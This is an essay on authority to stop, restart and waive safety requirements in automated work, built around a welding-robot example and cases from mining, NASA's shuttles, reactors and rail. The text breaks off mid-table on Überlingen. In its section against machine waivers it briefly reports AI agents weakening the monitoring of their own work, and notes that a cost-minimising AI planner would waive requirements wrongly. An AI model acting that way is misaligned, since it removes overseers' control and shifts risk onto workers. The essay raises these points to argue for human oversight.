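In August 2023, self-driving trucks at a coal mine in Queensland, Australia, lost their communications link. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), the operator of a manned excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was on the way back, the link returned, and a truck in position for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder. Nobody was hurt.

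*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella. Jacques le Roux, the chief inspector of coal mines, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill of the mining union called the collision a failure of safety systems. Both may be right, because equipment can work as designed within a poorly designed procedure. In NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), engineer Steve Yates asks what authority governed the truck's return to automatic operation. The published accounts don't mention anyone allowing it. In practice, the restored link served as permission to restart, although a working link doesn't show where people are standing.

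A similar incident in Western Australia put two people in the path of moving trucks. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, a communications trailer failed and two self-driving trucks stopped. They stopped only because vehicles near them had gone offline and the system kept a protective zone around each of those vehicles. The trucks were still connected, but two operators believed they had lost their link and went to recover them.

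As the operators were about to board the trucks, someone deactivated the last offline vehicle and its protective zone disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other moved out of the second truck's way.

These trucks had two stopped modes. In "exception" mode, which they were in, they could drive off as soon as the cause of the stop went away. In "suspended" mode, people could approach them safely. Indicator lights showed the mode, but the operators did not notice the lights. WorkSafe WA adds that earlier communication problems may have made people less alert to the danger.

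Engineers call a stop latched if it lasts until someone deliberately resets it. A latched stop would have prevented both incidents if the person resetting it had first made sure nobody was near the trucks. Sounding the horn gives people a chance to escape, but they may have only seconds to do so.

If every stop latched, a weak link that stopped 20 trucks three times a shift would leave someone with 60 stops to reset, and they would probably start resetting them without looking. Queensland's underground mines reported 42 unplanned withdrawals of workers in August 2023, 38 of them after a loss of power. The Queensland inspectors observed that many mines had similarly come to accept resetting the power or a fan repeatedly, over days or weeks, without finding out why it kept failing. They asked mines whether their limit was "2, 4, 9 or 12 trips". A firm could set the limit in advance, so that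 after the second stop with the same cause, nobody may restart the machine until an engineer has investigated.

### Who may allow a restart

US rules for offshore oil and gas separate the right to stop work from the right to restart it more clearly than most. They are in sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which date from 2013. Operators must give everyone on the facility the authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately.

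The person in charge of the work must make sure that it ends in an orderly and safe way, so the worker who calls for the stop does not have to know how to carry it out. This helps where an abrupt halt would be dangerous, because the worker can ask for a stop without choosing between category 0 and category 1.

Only the person with "ultimate work authority" can let the work resume, and they must first determine that there is no imminent danger. Operators must name this person and make sure everyone knows who it is, including when the role passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, one person has authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, the same person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

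| Decision | Who makes it offshore | A similar arrangement for the weld |
|---|---|---|
| Call a stop | Anyone | Anyone present, the controller or the planner |
| Carry it out safely | The person in charge of the work | The controller, in a way that the control engineer has designed |
| Allow a restart | The person with ultimate work authority | One named person on each shift |

Giving one named person the restart decision avoids a dangerous misunderstanding. If any of five people could restart the robot, one might do so while another was still inside the cell. When only one person decides, everyone who has a reason to keep the robot stopped can tell that person.

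The offshore rules have weaknesses. They do not require the worker who called the stop to agree to the restart, or even to explain the danger to the person who decides. Nor do they require that person to be independent of the production schedule. The restart decision must be put in writing "as soon as practicable", which could be after work has resumed. A firm could easily add a rule that whoever authorizes a restart must first speak to the worker who called the stop.

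Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, restarting a machine after a stop normally requires a deliberate action on a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard. The loss or return of a communications link must not make a machine start unexpectedly, as it did at Goonyella.

For mobile machines that work autonomously, such as driverless farm or construction vehicles, the Regulation adds a human supervisor who watches from a distance. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The controls may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see, directly or by camera, the area where the machine moves and works, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. If the supervision system is not active, the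 machine must not operate.

The requirement to see the area would have helped in both Australian incidents, where people were on the ground near trucks about to move. But the Regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A supervisor with 43 machines could comply on an ordinary day but face 43 restart decisions at once after a site-wide fault.

For the weld, a reading of 101 °C means the cause of the stop may have gone. Whether that is enough to start depends on what has happened since the stop. If the controller was only waiting for the steel to heat up, the welding engineer could approve an automatic start in advance, provided the sensor is correctly placed and nobody can enter the cell undetected.

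If the operator has opened the cell to look at the sensor, or the robot has already begun the weld, the stop should stay latched. The person with restart authority would then check the temperature at the joint with a second thermometer, find out why the first reading was low, and make sure the cell is empty. A half-finished weld also needs a new plan, because the approved plan was for an empty joint. If the steel still measures 92 °C, restart authority does not allow that person to go ahead with the weld.

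## Waiving a requirement

The workshop would need a waiver to weld at 92 °C. A waiver is an authorised decision that this one weld need not meet a requirement that applies to it. Unlike a stop, a waiver saves time by giving up some protection, and the people who lose that protection often have no say in the decision.

### Departures that are not waivers

Other decisions can also get the job past a reading of 92 °C. The details here are invented:

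| Kind | What happens on the weld | Position of the 100 °C requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The requirement is about the steel at the joint, where a calibrated thermometer reads 103 °C | Applies, and the weld meets it |
| Tolerance | The procedure gives the figure as "100 °C, plus or minus 10" | Applies, and the weld meets it |
| Exception written into the rule | The standard lets steel under 12 mm thick start at 75 °C, and this steel is 10 mm thick | Does not apply |
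| Maintenance bypass | A technician disconnects the sensor to replace it, with the torch locked off | Applies, but nobody is welding |
| Change to the rule | After tests, the rule's owner lowers the minimum to 90 °C for this steel | No longer exists for this steel |
| Waiver | An authorised person accepts 92 °C for this seam only | Applies, and the weld does not meet it |
| Violation | The operator warms the sensor with a lighter until it reads 100 °C | Applies, and the weld does not meet it |

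These differences determine who may decide. A rule engine can apply a tolerance or a written exception because neither requires judgment. Interpreting a requirement takes someone who knows what the standard means, and that person must apply the same interpretation afterwards. If they decide today that "100 °C" refers to the temperature of the joint, they must still use the joint's temperature tomorrow, when the sensor reads 104 °C and the joint is at 95 °C.

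A bypass becomes a violation if the technician forgets to reconnect the sensor before the robot goes back to work. If the workshop grants the same waiver on every job, it has in effect changed the rule without the tests that a change should have.

Anyone who finds the waiver process slow has a reason to call a departure from a requirement something milder. Such relabeling happened before both the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents.

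### Six waivers in a row

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA had repeatedly waived restrictions concerning these seals.

One waiver concerned the design requirement that the joint be fail-safe, meaning that it would stay safe if a part failed. NASA reclassified the joint in 1982 as having no reliable backup, and waived the requirement in March 1983. According to the Presidential Commission, the shuttle programme manager approved the reclassification after a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project. Some other offices had agreed in writing, but the board that controlled requirements did not meet.

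The later waivers concerned individual flights. In 1985 engineers found that hot gas had eroded a backup O-ring, which meant that the main one had failed. Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred NASA from flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He waived it for six flights in a row. The justification in one entry in the record was a leak check and a small-scale test in which O-rings had survived erosion. The Presidential Commission also found a handwritten note on the record that the project manager could waive the constraint.

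Mulloy's decisions to lift the constraint were waivers because the cause remained. Lifting it after a repair would have been a restart permission. The launch director and the two most senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

On the evening before the last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53 °F (12 °C). The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. This disagreement did not reach the senior managers either.

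The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that Mulloy had not broken NASA's rules, although the commission's hearings had treated the waivers as reckless. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of studying the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that they complied fully with the rules. If Vaughan is right, better compliance would not have helped, because the rules let the manager of a project set aside a restriction on that project without telling anyone senior.

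### Three thousand open waivers

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and the damaged wing failed on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's designers had not allowed for such strikes, so each one departed from the specification. After the first, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Later strikes counted as evidence that it could, and managers came to treat them as routine.

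Once an organisation stops calling something a departure from a requirement, nobody has to request a waiver for it. Similarly, the shuttle programme manager at the time of the Challenger accident testified that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports passed from one flight to the next.

The board also found that NASA had granted formal waivers for 3,233 (77%) of the 4,222 items on its critical items list whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. It had left more than 36% of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

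Each waiver may have been reasonable by itself. Suppose that each of the 3,233 items had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given flight, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would fail was then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,233 ≈ 0.32%

or about 1 in 310 per flight. Over 100 flights it would be 28%. An engineer who sees one request at a time sees only the one in a million, so somebody also has to keep track of the total.

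The programme's managers were badly placed to do this, because they were responsible for schedule and cost as well as for technical requirements and waivers. The safety staff depended on the programme for funding. One safety official at NASA's Johnson Space Center had roles in the programme, the centre and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

The board recommended that an independent technical authority own the requirements and be the only body that could waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to Warwick in the trade magazine Flight International.

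The person who asks for a waiver gains from it straight away, so somebody else should judge whether the gain is worth the risk. Fama and Jensen's argument for separating decision management from decision control supports this.

The burden of proof matters as much as who decides. Both investigations found that NASA had in effect asked engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe, when its managers should have had to show that it was safe. Similarly, the person requesting a waiver should have to justify it, even if objectors cannot prove that the weld will crack.

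### NASA's present rules

NASA traces its present system of technical authorities to the board's recommendation. Technical authorities are named individuals who independently oversee programmes in engineering, in safety and mission assurance, and in health and medicine. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, guidance from the years after Columbia, requires the organisations that agreed to a requirement to agree to any waiver of it, unless they have formally delegated that power. It also requires someone to tell the next level of management about the waiver, which would have brought Mulloy's six waivers to Aldrich's attention.

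NASA's *Technical Authority Process* states that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work". An engineering authority could also manage a project's systems engineering, but anyone in both roles could not make the decisions on boards that waived certain requirements.

NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), which runs until 21 December 2026, contains the current rules for relief from safety and mission assurance requirements. Everyone must comply with every requirement unless the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, or someone with delegated authority, has formally granted relief. The chief delegates most decisions to the technical authority on each programme or project, but keeps some areas, including nuclear safety in flight and the rules for spacecraft that carry people. This is less centralised than the single authority that the Columbia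 board proposed, but the project manager still does not make the decision.

A request has to contain ten items. Most of them carry over to the weld:

| NASA's request must give | On the weld |
|---|---|
| The requirement and the proposed departure | At least 100 °C; this seam at 92 °C |
| Why compliance is impossible or undesirable | The workshop would need a reason not to heat the steel for another ten minutes |
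| The change in risk to the public, the workforce and property | A higher chance of a crack, and of a burst |
| Confirmation that no law or higher requirement forbids it | A check of the pressure vessel regulations |
| When the work will comply, if ever | Never, since nobody can preheat a finished weld |
| Other ways of managing the risk | Insulating blankets to slow the cooling; a later search for cracks |
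| The technical authority's findings | An assessment by an engineer outside the project |
| Formal agreement from the people who will bear the risk | The people who will work beside the vessel, or their representative |

The planner's request fails on the second row. The planner could be right that eight degrees will not matter, but it gives no reason why the workshop can't wait ten minutes. The request would be stronger if more heat would damage a valve beside the joint.

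The last row is the hardest to transfer. NASA can ask astronauts, who know the risk and can refuse to fly. But a pressure vessel may stand for thirty years in a factory whose future workers nobody can identify. Someone has to speak for those workers, and it should not be the person whose schedule the waiver would help.

NASA cannot waive requirements that come from outside the agency. If a project wants relief from a federal or state safety regulation, headquarters passes the request to the responsible government body. Similarly, who can waive the weld's 100 °C requirement depends on where it came from. If the workshop chose the figure to leave a margin above the standard's minimum, it can authorise one of its own engineers to waive the requirement. If the figure comes from the customer's contract, the customer has to agree. If the law makes it binding, nobody in the workshop can waive it,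 regardless of their knowledge of the steel.

### Emergency powers in reactors and aircraft

Operators of an overheating reactor don't have time to apply to headquarters for a waiver. In the US, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) allow a nuclear plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is reasonable, it is needed immediately to protect the public, and no action within the licence that would protect them adequately is immediately apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

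The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that "at least" means the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. These staff need neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of someone who has one. An industry template had required both the more senior person and a licensed senior operator to sign. The commission accepted this as one way to comply but did not require it.

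This is hard to reconcile with the principle that authority should not exceed ability. A senior manager may be better at weighing an evacuation against a release of radiation, but the licensed operator is more likely to know what opening a particular valve will do. The template's double approval is safer whenever there are a few minutes to spare.

Newer American rules for commercial reactors keep the same emergency power. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, as they stood in July 2026, let a reactor follow demand from the electricity grid if an automatic system or a licensed person can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safety. An automatic system may therefore refuse a demand on its own, but it may not authorise an emergency departure from the licence, which still needs prior approval from a licensed person.

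In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general operating rules, but only as far as the emergency requires (title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, section 91.3(b)). For example, aircraft below 10,000 feet may not normally exceed 250 knots, but a pilot with a fire on board may fly faster to reach a runway.

A pilot who plans to depart from the usual rules at an air show applies beforehand for a certificate allowing it. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Regulatory Waivers and Authorizations*, the agency may delegate the power to grant these certificates, but only in line with each office's area of responsibility.

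| | Waiver at NASA | Reactor emergency | Emergency in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A safety authority outside project management | At least a licensed senior operator | The pilot in command |
| Time for the decision | As long as the request takes | Before the action | Seconds, if necessary |
| Limit | The departure described in the request | What the public immediately needs | What the emergency requires |
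| Record | The request and the acceptance of risk | Notice to the regulator within an hour, for departures from technical specifications | A written report if the regulator asks for one |

When there is less time to decide, the power to waive a requirement moves to people closer to the scene, and a review afterwards replaces some of the scrutiny beforehand. A pilot's decision in an emergency also has a safeguard that a distant manager's lacks, because the pilot shares the passengers' danger if the decision is wrong.

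### The substitute signal at Bad Aibling

Two passenger trains collided head-on in Germany after a person overrode a machine that had stopped correctly. The accident happened on a single-track line near Bad Aibling, Bavaria, on the morning of 9 February 2016. Twelve people died and more than 80 were injured.

The line had an interlocking, a rule engine that prevents a dispatcher from giving two trains conflicting routes. The dispatcher had already set a route for the train coming from Bad Aibling, so the interlocking kept the signal red for the train waiting at Kolbermoor, the next station. The dispatcher, who had been playing a game on his phone, was mistaken about where the trains were due to pass. He displayed a substitute signal, a set of white lights used to direct a driver past a red signal, and the train at Kolbermoor set off towards the other one.

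When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency call, but he selected the wrong function on the radio, so the call did not reach the drivers. A court later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide and bodily harm.

The railway's rules allow the substitute signal as an exception, mainly for when a signal or track detector fails. Before using it, the dispatcher must make sure that the line is clear, so a human check replaces the interlocking's check. At Bad Aibling the dispatcher used the signal without meeting that condition, which made it a violation, not a waiver. The equipment still displayed the white lights, so he was able to use the override in cases where he had no right to.

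The accident supports letting machines order a stop that people cannot override, since twelve people would probably have lived if the dispatcher had been unable to override the red signal. It does not support the idea that people can be trusted with overrides because they can be held accountable for them. The dispatcher was held accountable in court, but his accountability did not prevent the accident.

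Removing the override would also be dangerous, because a failed detector could then strand a train in a tunnel, possibly with a fire on board. A better remedy is to make the override rules depend on why the machine has stopped. When a detector has failed, the machine has no data on whether the line is clear, so a person who checks adds information. If the interlocking has given the line to an oncoming train, there is positive evidence of danger, and an override should require action by more than one person, such as confirmation from a second dispatcher.

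This would add little delay. Suppose dispatchers on a network meet such a conflict 1,000 times, the interlocking is wrong 999 times, and each second check takes five minutes. The checks would delay trains by about 83 hours in total and prevent one head-on collision. The same distinction would let an engineer at the weld with a second thermometer overrule a dead sensor fairly easily, but not a working one that reads 92 °C.

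### The case against letting machines waive

If people misuse the power to waive requirements, general trust in people is not enough reason to deny it to machines. The usual argument is that safety requirements protect people whom the vessel could injure and who have not accepted that risk. A waiver moves risk onto them, so only someone who understands the rule's purpose and can be held accountable for the decision may grant one. A machine cannot be held accountable, so it may not waive the requirement, though it may still stop the weld.

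Some requirements protect people who have accepted the risk, such as astronauts, and others protect only equipment. If a limit on the torch current exists solely to make the torch tip last longer, a firm could reasonably let the planner exceed it. But somebody has to establish beforehand that the limit has no other purpose, because it might also keep the weld sound.

Waivers do not always increase risk either. An emergency departure is supposed to reduce it, and blankets and a later inspection might fully make up for eight missing degrees. The trouble is that the person who judges this often gains from the waiver and bears little of the loss. Suppose waiting costs the workshop C = €5,000, welding at 92 °C raises the chance of a burst by Δp = 0.2 percentage points, and a burst causes a loss of L = €5 million. Waiving makes sense for everyone taken together only if

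Δp × L < C

Here the added risk amounts to an expected loss of €10,000, so the workshop should wait. But if the workshop would pay only a share s of the loss, it compares s × Δp × L with C. If s is one fifth, the risk appears to cost €2,000 and the waiver appears to save €3,000. An AI planner that the workshop has set up to minimise its own costs would consistently make the same mistake.

Understanding a requirement's purpose helps a person judge when it can be waived. Someone who knows that preheating slows the cooling may accept 92 °C with blankets, while someone who thinks it merely dries the steel may accept any dry joint, however cold. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example of how easily a robot can mistake a rule's purpose. The robot puts a glass beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and a person says, "Not there." The rule might be to keep drinks away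 from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop, the old spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

Their robot learns such unstated rules from feedback, but it cannot relax a rule that people have declared, even if the action the rule forbids would physically succeed. The system ran only in simulation and could not yet adjust reliably to changed requirements. The researchers make no claim about safety.

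A lack of understanding is a weak reason to permanently bar all machines from granting waivers. A language model can already explain why welders preheat steel, perhaps better than a shift supervisor can. Understanding a requirement also makes a good waiver possible but does not ensure one, since Mulloy had a technical rationale for his waivers too.

The remaining argument is that machines cannot answer for a decision under present law. However, a person can answer for what a machine does within limits that person has approved. The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than it seems to, which is that a machine may not create an exemption unless an authorised person has approved the terms.

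Even if the law changed, there would still be reasons not to let an AI system waive requirements. A system that has to finish a weld and can waive the preheat can finish sooner by waiving it, so the requirement works only as long as the system restrains itself. OpenAI has reported that some of its AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. An AI planner's mistake can also spread further than an engineer's, because the same model may plan welds in fifty workshops on the same morning. A wrong waiver is also harder to notice than a wrong stop, because the weld looks like any other until it cracks.

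### Emergencies too fast for people

Some dangers leave no time to ask anyone for a waiver. Two aircraft on a collision course may have less than half a minute to avoid each other, and air traffic control may have told each crew to hold its altitude. Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system, which detects the other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. American rules normally forbid pilots to deviate from a controller's clearance, but allow it when they are following this system's instructions.

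Regulators decided in advance that the system's advice should take priority over the clearance in this situation and wrote the exception into the rule, so the system itself does not waive the clearance. Similarly, automatic protection can shut down a reactor in seconds without anyone's permission because the licence already provides for it. The senior operator's approval is for situations that the licence did not foresee.

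Designers can prepare for most fast emergencies like this, but not for all. Suppose a driverless truck can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a line that its rules forbid it to cross, and nobody wrote an exception. If machines may not waive rules, the truck brakes and may still hit the person. But if designers let the truck break any rule whenever it predicted a benefit, every mistaken prediction could cause a violation, and the software that misread the Tempe pedestrian shows how wrong a prediction can be. It is better to add a narrow exception, such as letting the truck cross the line at low speed if sensors show that the other lane is empty, although designers will sometimes add it only after someone has been hit.

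### Better information and agreed exceptions

The planner may have more information than the engineer. Suppose it combines readings from ten sensors and calculates that the joint is at 102 °C, although the main sensor reads 92 °C. That is evidence that the weld meets the requirement, so no waiver is necessary. The engineer can check the temperature with a second thermometer.

If the joint really is at 92 °C and the planner has data from 500 sound welds at that temperature, it has a good case for changing the rule. The rule's owner should review the data and check whether anyone monitored those welds long enough to see late cracks. The data doesn't determine who should bear the remaining risk, or whether the workshop's saving justifies that risk.

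People could turn much of this knowledge into exceptions agreed in advance. The welding engineer might approve a rule that 90 °C is enough for one grade of steel, up to 15 mm thick, with insulating blankets in place. The controller could then allow the weld at 92 °C without calling anyone. It would be applying the rule, and the engineer who approved the exception would be accountable for it.

The wording of an exception determines how much is left to the machine. "At least 90 °C for this grade, up to 15 mm, with blankets" leaves it nothing to decide, whereas "at least 100 °C unless the planner considers it unnecessary" lets the planner decide when the requirement applies. A useful test is whether two engineers, checking the records independently, would agree on whether the conditions were met. The exception also needs an expiry date and a count of how often the controller uses it. If it applies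 to one weld in a thousand, the engineer probably judged it correctly, but if it soon applies to half of them, the workshop has changed its preheat rule and the engineer should have evidence for the change.

### Stops that breach a duty

Some machines, such as hospital ventilators and the cooling pumps of a shut-down reactor, are required to keep running. A controller that stops one of these machines waives that requirement. A blanket permission for machines to stop would therefore implicitly permit their controllers to waive this requirement.

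Fire pumps are exempt from a protection that ordinary electric motors have. An ordinary motor has a device that cuts the power if the motor draws too much current, because it could overheat and burn out. The US National Electrical Code, however, generally requires the supply to a fire pump to carry the current of a jammed motor indefinitely. The pump may destroy itself, but it will not be switched off during a fire to protect its motor. The code gives the building's water supply priority over the motor, which settles the conflict before any fire starts.

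A machine may therefore stop work by itself only if stopping breaches no requirement, including any duty to keep something running. If stopping would breach such a duty, an authorised person has to decide in advance which requirement to waive, and the machine applies that decision. If nobody has decided, the machine should keep the essential function running, stop whatever it safely can, and call someone authorised to decide.

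During the weld, a requirement of this kind applies to the heater once the arc has started. Suppose the heater's own sensor then indicates that the heater is overheating. The controller can stop the torch, but it should switch off the heater only if the welding engineer has already ranked the danger of a fire above that of a crack.

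## Why human roles are not interchangeable

Suppose the site manager, the most senior person in the workshop, signs the plan to weld at 92 °C. The robot should still not start, because the manager has authority over the schedule and the staff but not over the temperature of the steel. Recording only that a human approved the plan would be accurate but would omit this limit. A useful record has to name the person, the role in which they acted and the decision they had the authority to make.

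### What defines a role

A scoped role is a human role whose authority covers only named subjects, stages and conditions. The firm also has to decide who is fit to hold it, which depends on competence and independence. The welding engineer's appointment might look like this:

| Part | The welding engineer's role |
|---|---|
| Subject | The joint, the preheat temperature and the welding current |
| Stage | From the first plan until the arc starts |
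| Conditions | Carbon steel up to 20 mm thick, in this workshop, until the end of the year |
| Competence | Holds a qualification for these steels, and has planned a weld without the AI in the past six months |
| Independence | Did not dictate the plan under review, and earns no bonus for finishing early |

The competence row includes a time limit because skills fade. Ghanem cites Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people intervene less often, in harder cases and with less practice. He therefore recommends scheduling regular practice without the machine.

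*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines a role by its authority, how its holder interacts with the system, and context such as expertise and workload. In the paper's example, a law firm uses AI to review contracts. A paralegal checks each change the AI suggests, while a senior lawyer oversees the process and seldom intervenes. Both have supervisory authority, but they hold different roles because one validates and the other monitors. In safety-critical work, the definition must also include the subject the person knows about. Otherwise, two people who both check the planner's output would appear to have the same role, even if one knows about steel and the other about robot guarding.

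### Four people and one repair

Each of four people involved in the repair can settle some questions and not others:

| Person | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Welding engineer | Whether the plan suits this steel | Whether people may work beside the robot cell |
| Safety reviewer | Whether the guards protect people near the cell | Which welding current to use |
| Site manager | Which job goes first, and who works on it | Whether to skip ten minutes of heating |
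| Owner's representative | Whether to repair the vessel or replace it | Whether to relax a legal minimum |

Any of the four approvers may stop the work, but all four must approve it, because each judges a different matter. If the safety reviewer, the manager and the owner's representative have signed but the fourth approver has not, nobody has judged whether the steel is warm enough.

An equally qualified engineer from a neighbouring project could probably judge it, but may not know about the vessel's earlier repairs. If the two engineers disagreed, the operator would not know whose decision to follow. The workshop can solve both problems by briefing the second engineer and formally handing over the role. Appointing the inspector instead would create a conflict of interest, because an inspector who accepted 92 °C would later examine the same weld for cracks and have a reason not to find any.

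### Operators, supervisors and accountable owners

Ghanem argues that much of the confusion about human oversight comes from treating it as one job, and divides it into three:

| Role | Authority | Timescale | What the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approves or performs individual actions | One action at a time | Skill at the task, the relevant information and enough time |
| Supervisor | Watches a machine that acts within an approved envelope, can veto or halt it, and checks a sample afterwards | While the machine runs | A view of the whole process, and help in staying alert |
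| Accountable owner | Owns the requirements, decides how far the machine may act alone, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome | Before the work starts and for as long as the system is in use | Independence from the team that builds or runs the AI |

In the welding example, Ghanem's "operator" is the welding engineer who approves each plan, not the person at the robot's controls. The supervisor might watch six robots from a control room, and the accountable owner might be the firm's technical director.

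Swapping the supervisor, the welding engineer and the technical director would remove a safeguard even if all three were excellent engineers. The supervisor sees too little of any one weld to approve its plan. The welding engineer sees each plan but may not notice that the share of welds needing rework has doubled since spring. The technical director can change the requirements but is rarely there when a robot arm has to stop.

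The roles a firm needs depend on how much the machine does alone. The operator matters most when a person approves each action, and the supervisor matters most when the machine works within set limits. Even a fully autonomous machine has an owner who is accountable for it.

The scheme is less clear about who sets the envelope. In one place the supervisor defines and adjusts it within the owner's policy, and in another the owner defines it. This matters because a wider envelope means fewer interruptions for the supervisor, who therefore has a reason to widen it. A firm could let the supervisor narrow the envelope at any time but require the owner to approve any widening, because widening it by mistake removes protection, which is more serious than the time lost by narrowing it by mistake.

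The accountable owner's power to accept risk may also need to be separated from responsibility for delivery. Even an owner who is independent of the AI team could accept a risk to meet a delivery date they are responsible for. NASA avoids this by having technical authorities outside project management decide on waivers.

### Three legal roles for self-driving vehicles

British law has begun to divide up the job of the driver. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates three roles:

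| Role | Main duties | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, a company that stands behind the vehicle | To ensure that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally | If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation; the company can also face financial penalties |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving | To be fit to drive, and to take over when the vehicle demands it | Commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself |
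| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | To detect and respond to problems during the journey | Can face financial penalties |

Every authorised vehicle needs a self-driving entity, and a journey without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator. The operator's duties include keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns, according to the UK Parliament's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight can lead to two years in prison, or life imprisonment if someone dies.

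The user-in-charge's immunity is narrow. It covers speeding by the software, for example, but not being drunk or having no licence, because the user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person chooses to leave the vehicle. A person loses the immunity by tampering with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. It is also a crime to switch on self-driving when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state. In court, the person who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which will often depend on the vehicle's logs.

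The same person can change roles without leaving the seat. In this invented example, the vehicle allows ten seconds for a handover:

| Time | Event | Responsibility for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The person drives onto a motorway | The person has it |
| 14:05:00 | The person switches on self-driving | The person becomes the user-in-charge and is immune |
| 14:30:00 | The vehicle demands that the person take over | The person is still immune |
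| 14:30:10 | The ten seconds end and the person is asleep | The person loses the immunity without having touched the wheel |

The Act calls this signal a transition demand. The government must set requirements designed to make the demand noticeable to anyone who might be the user-in-charge, including disabled people, and to allow enough time for the handover. The vehicle has to keep driving safely during that time, give a second signal when the time runs out, and cope safely if nobody responds. For example, if it breaches that last requirement by swerving instead of stopping safely, the sleeping person is not guilty of an offence that results from the swerve.

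This division is consistent with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, as long as the handover works. Under the Act, a vehicle does not count as self-driving if someone has to watch the road, ready to intervene at once, so the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe would have been a driver and would not have had immunity.

### The Act in practice

Nobody in Britain has the user-in-charge's immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, contains a draft that proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The user-in-charge's legal position depends on handovers, but the draft leaves their safety to later rules. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*,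 expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

A permit scheme open since 15 May 2026 allows trials of passenger services without a driver. London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and Wayve launched on 3 September, did not use it. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the city licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. The driver therefore keeps full responsibility while mostly monitoring the software, as the operator in Tempe did.

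People can also misunderstand which role they hold. Someone who mistakes a driver-assistance system for a self-driving one may stop watching the road because they believe the law protects them. From January 2027, new UK regulations will restrict how companies market automated vehicles. Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, believe the aim is to distinguish self-driving systems from those that only assist a driver.

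Removing a human role can also leave nobody to do some of its duties, even when a machine takes over the main task. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the vehicles on trial cannot take wheelchairs, and that companies plan to run them without a driver to help older or disabled passengers. The Assembly's transport committee heard no convincing plan for passengers who fall ill or are assaulted. Before a firm removes a role, it should list everything the person in it does, not just the task that the machine will perform.

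### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because their crews followed different sources of instruction. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them children, and the Boeing two pilots. All 71 people died. Germany's accident investigators published their report in 2004.

An air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet. He noticed the conflict late. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic collision avoidance system.

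| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
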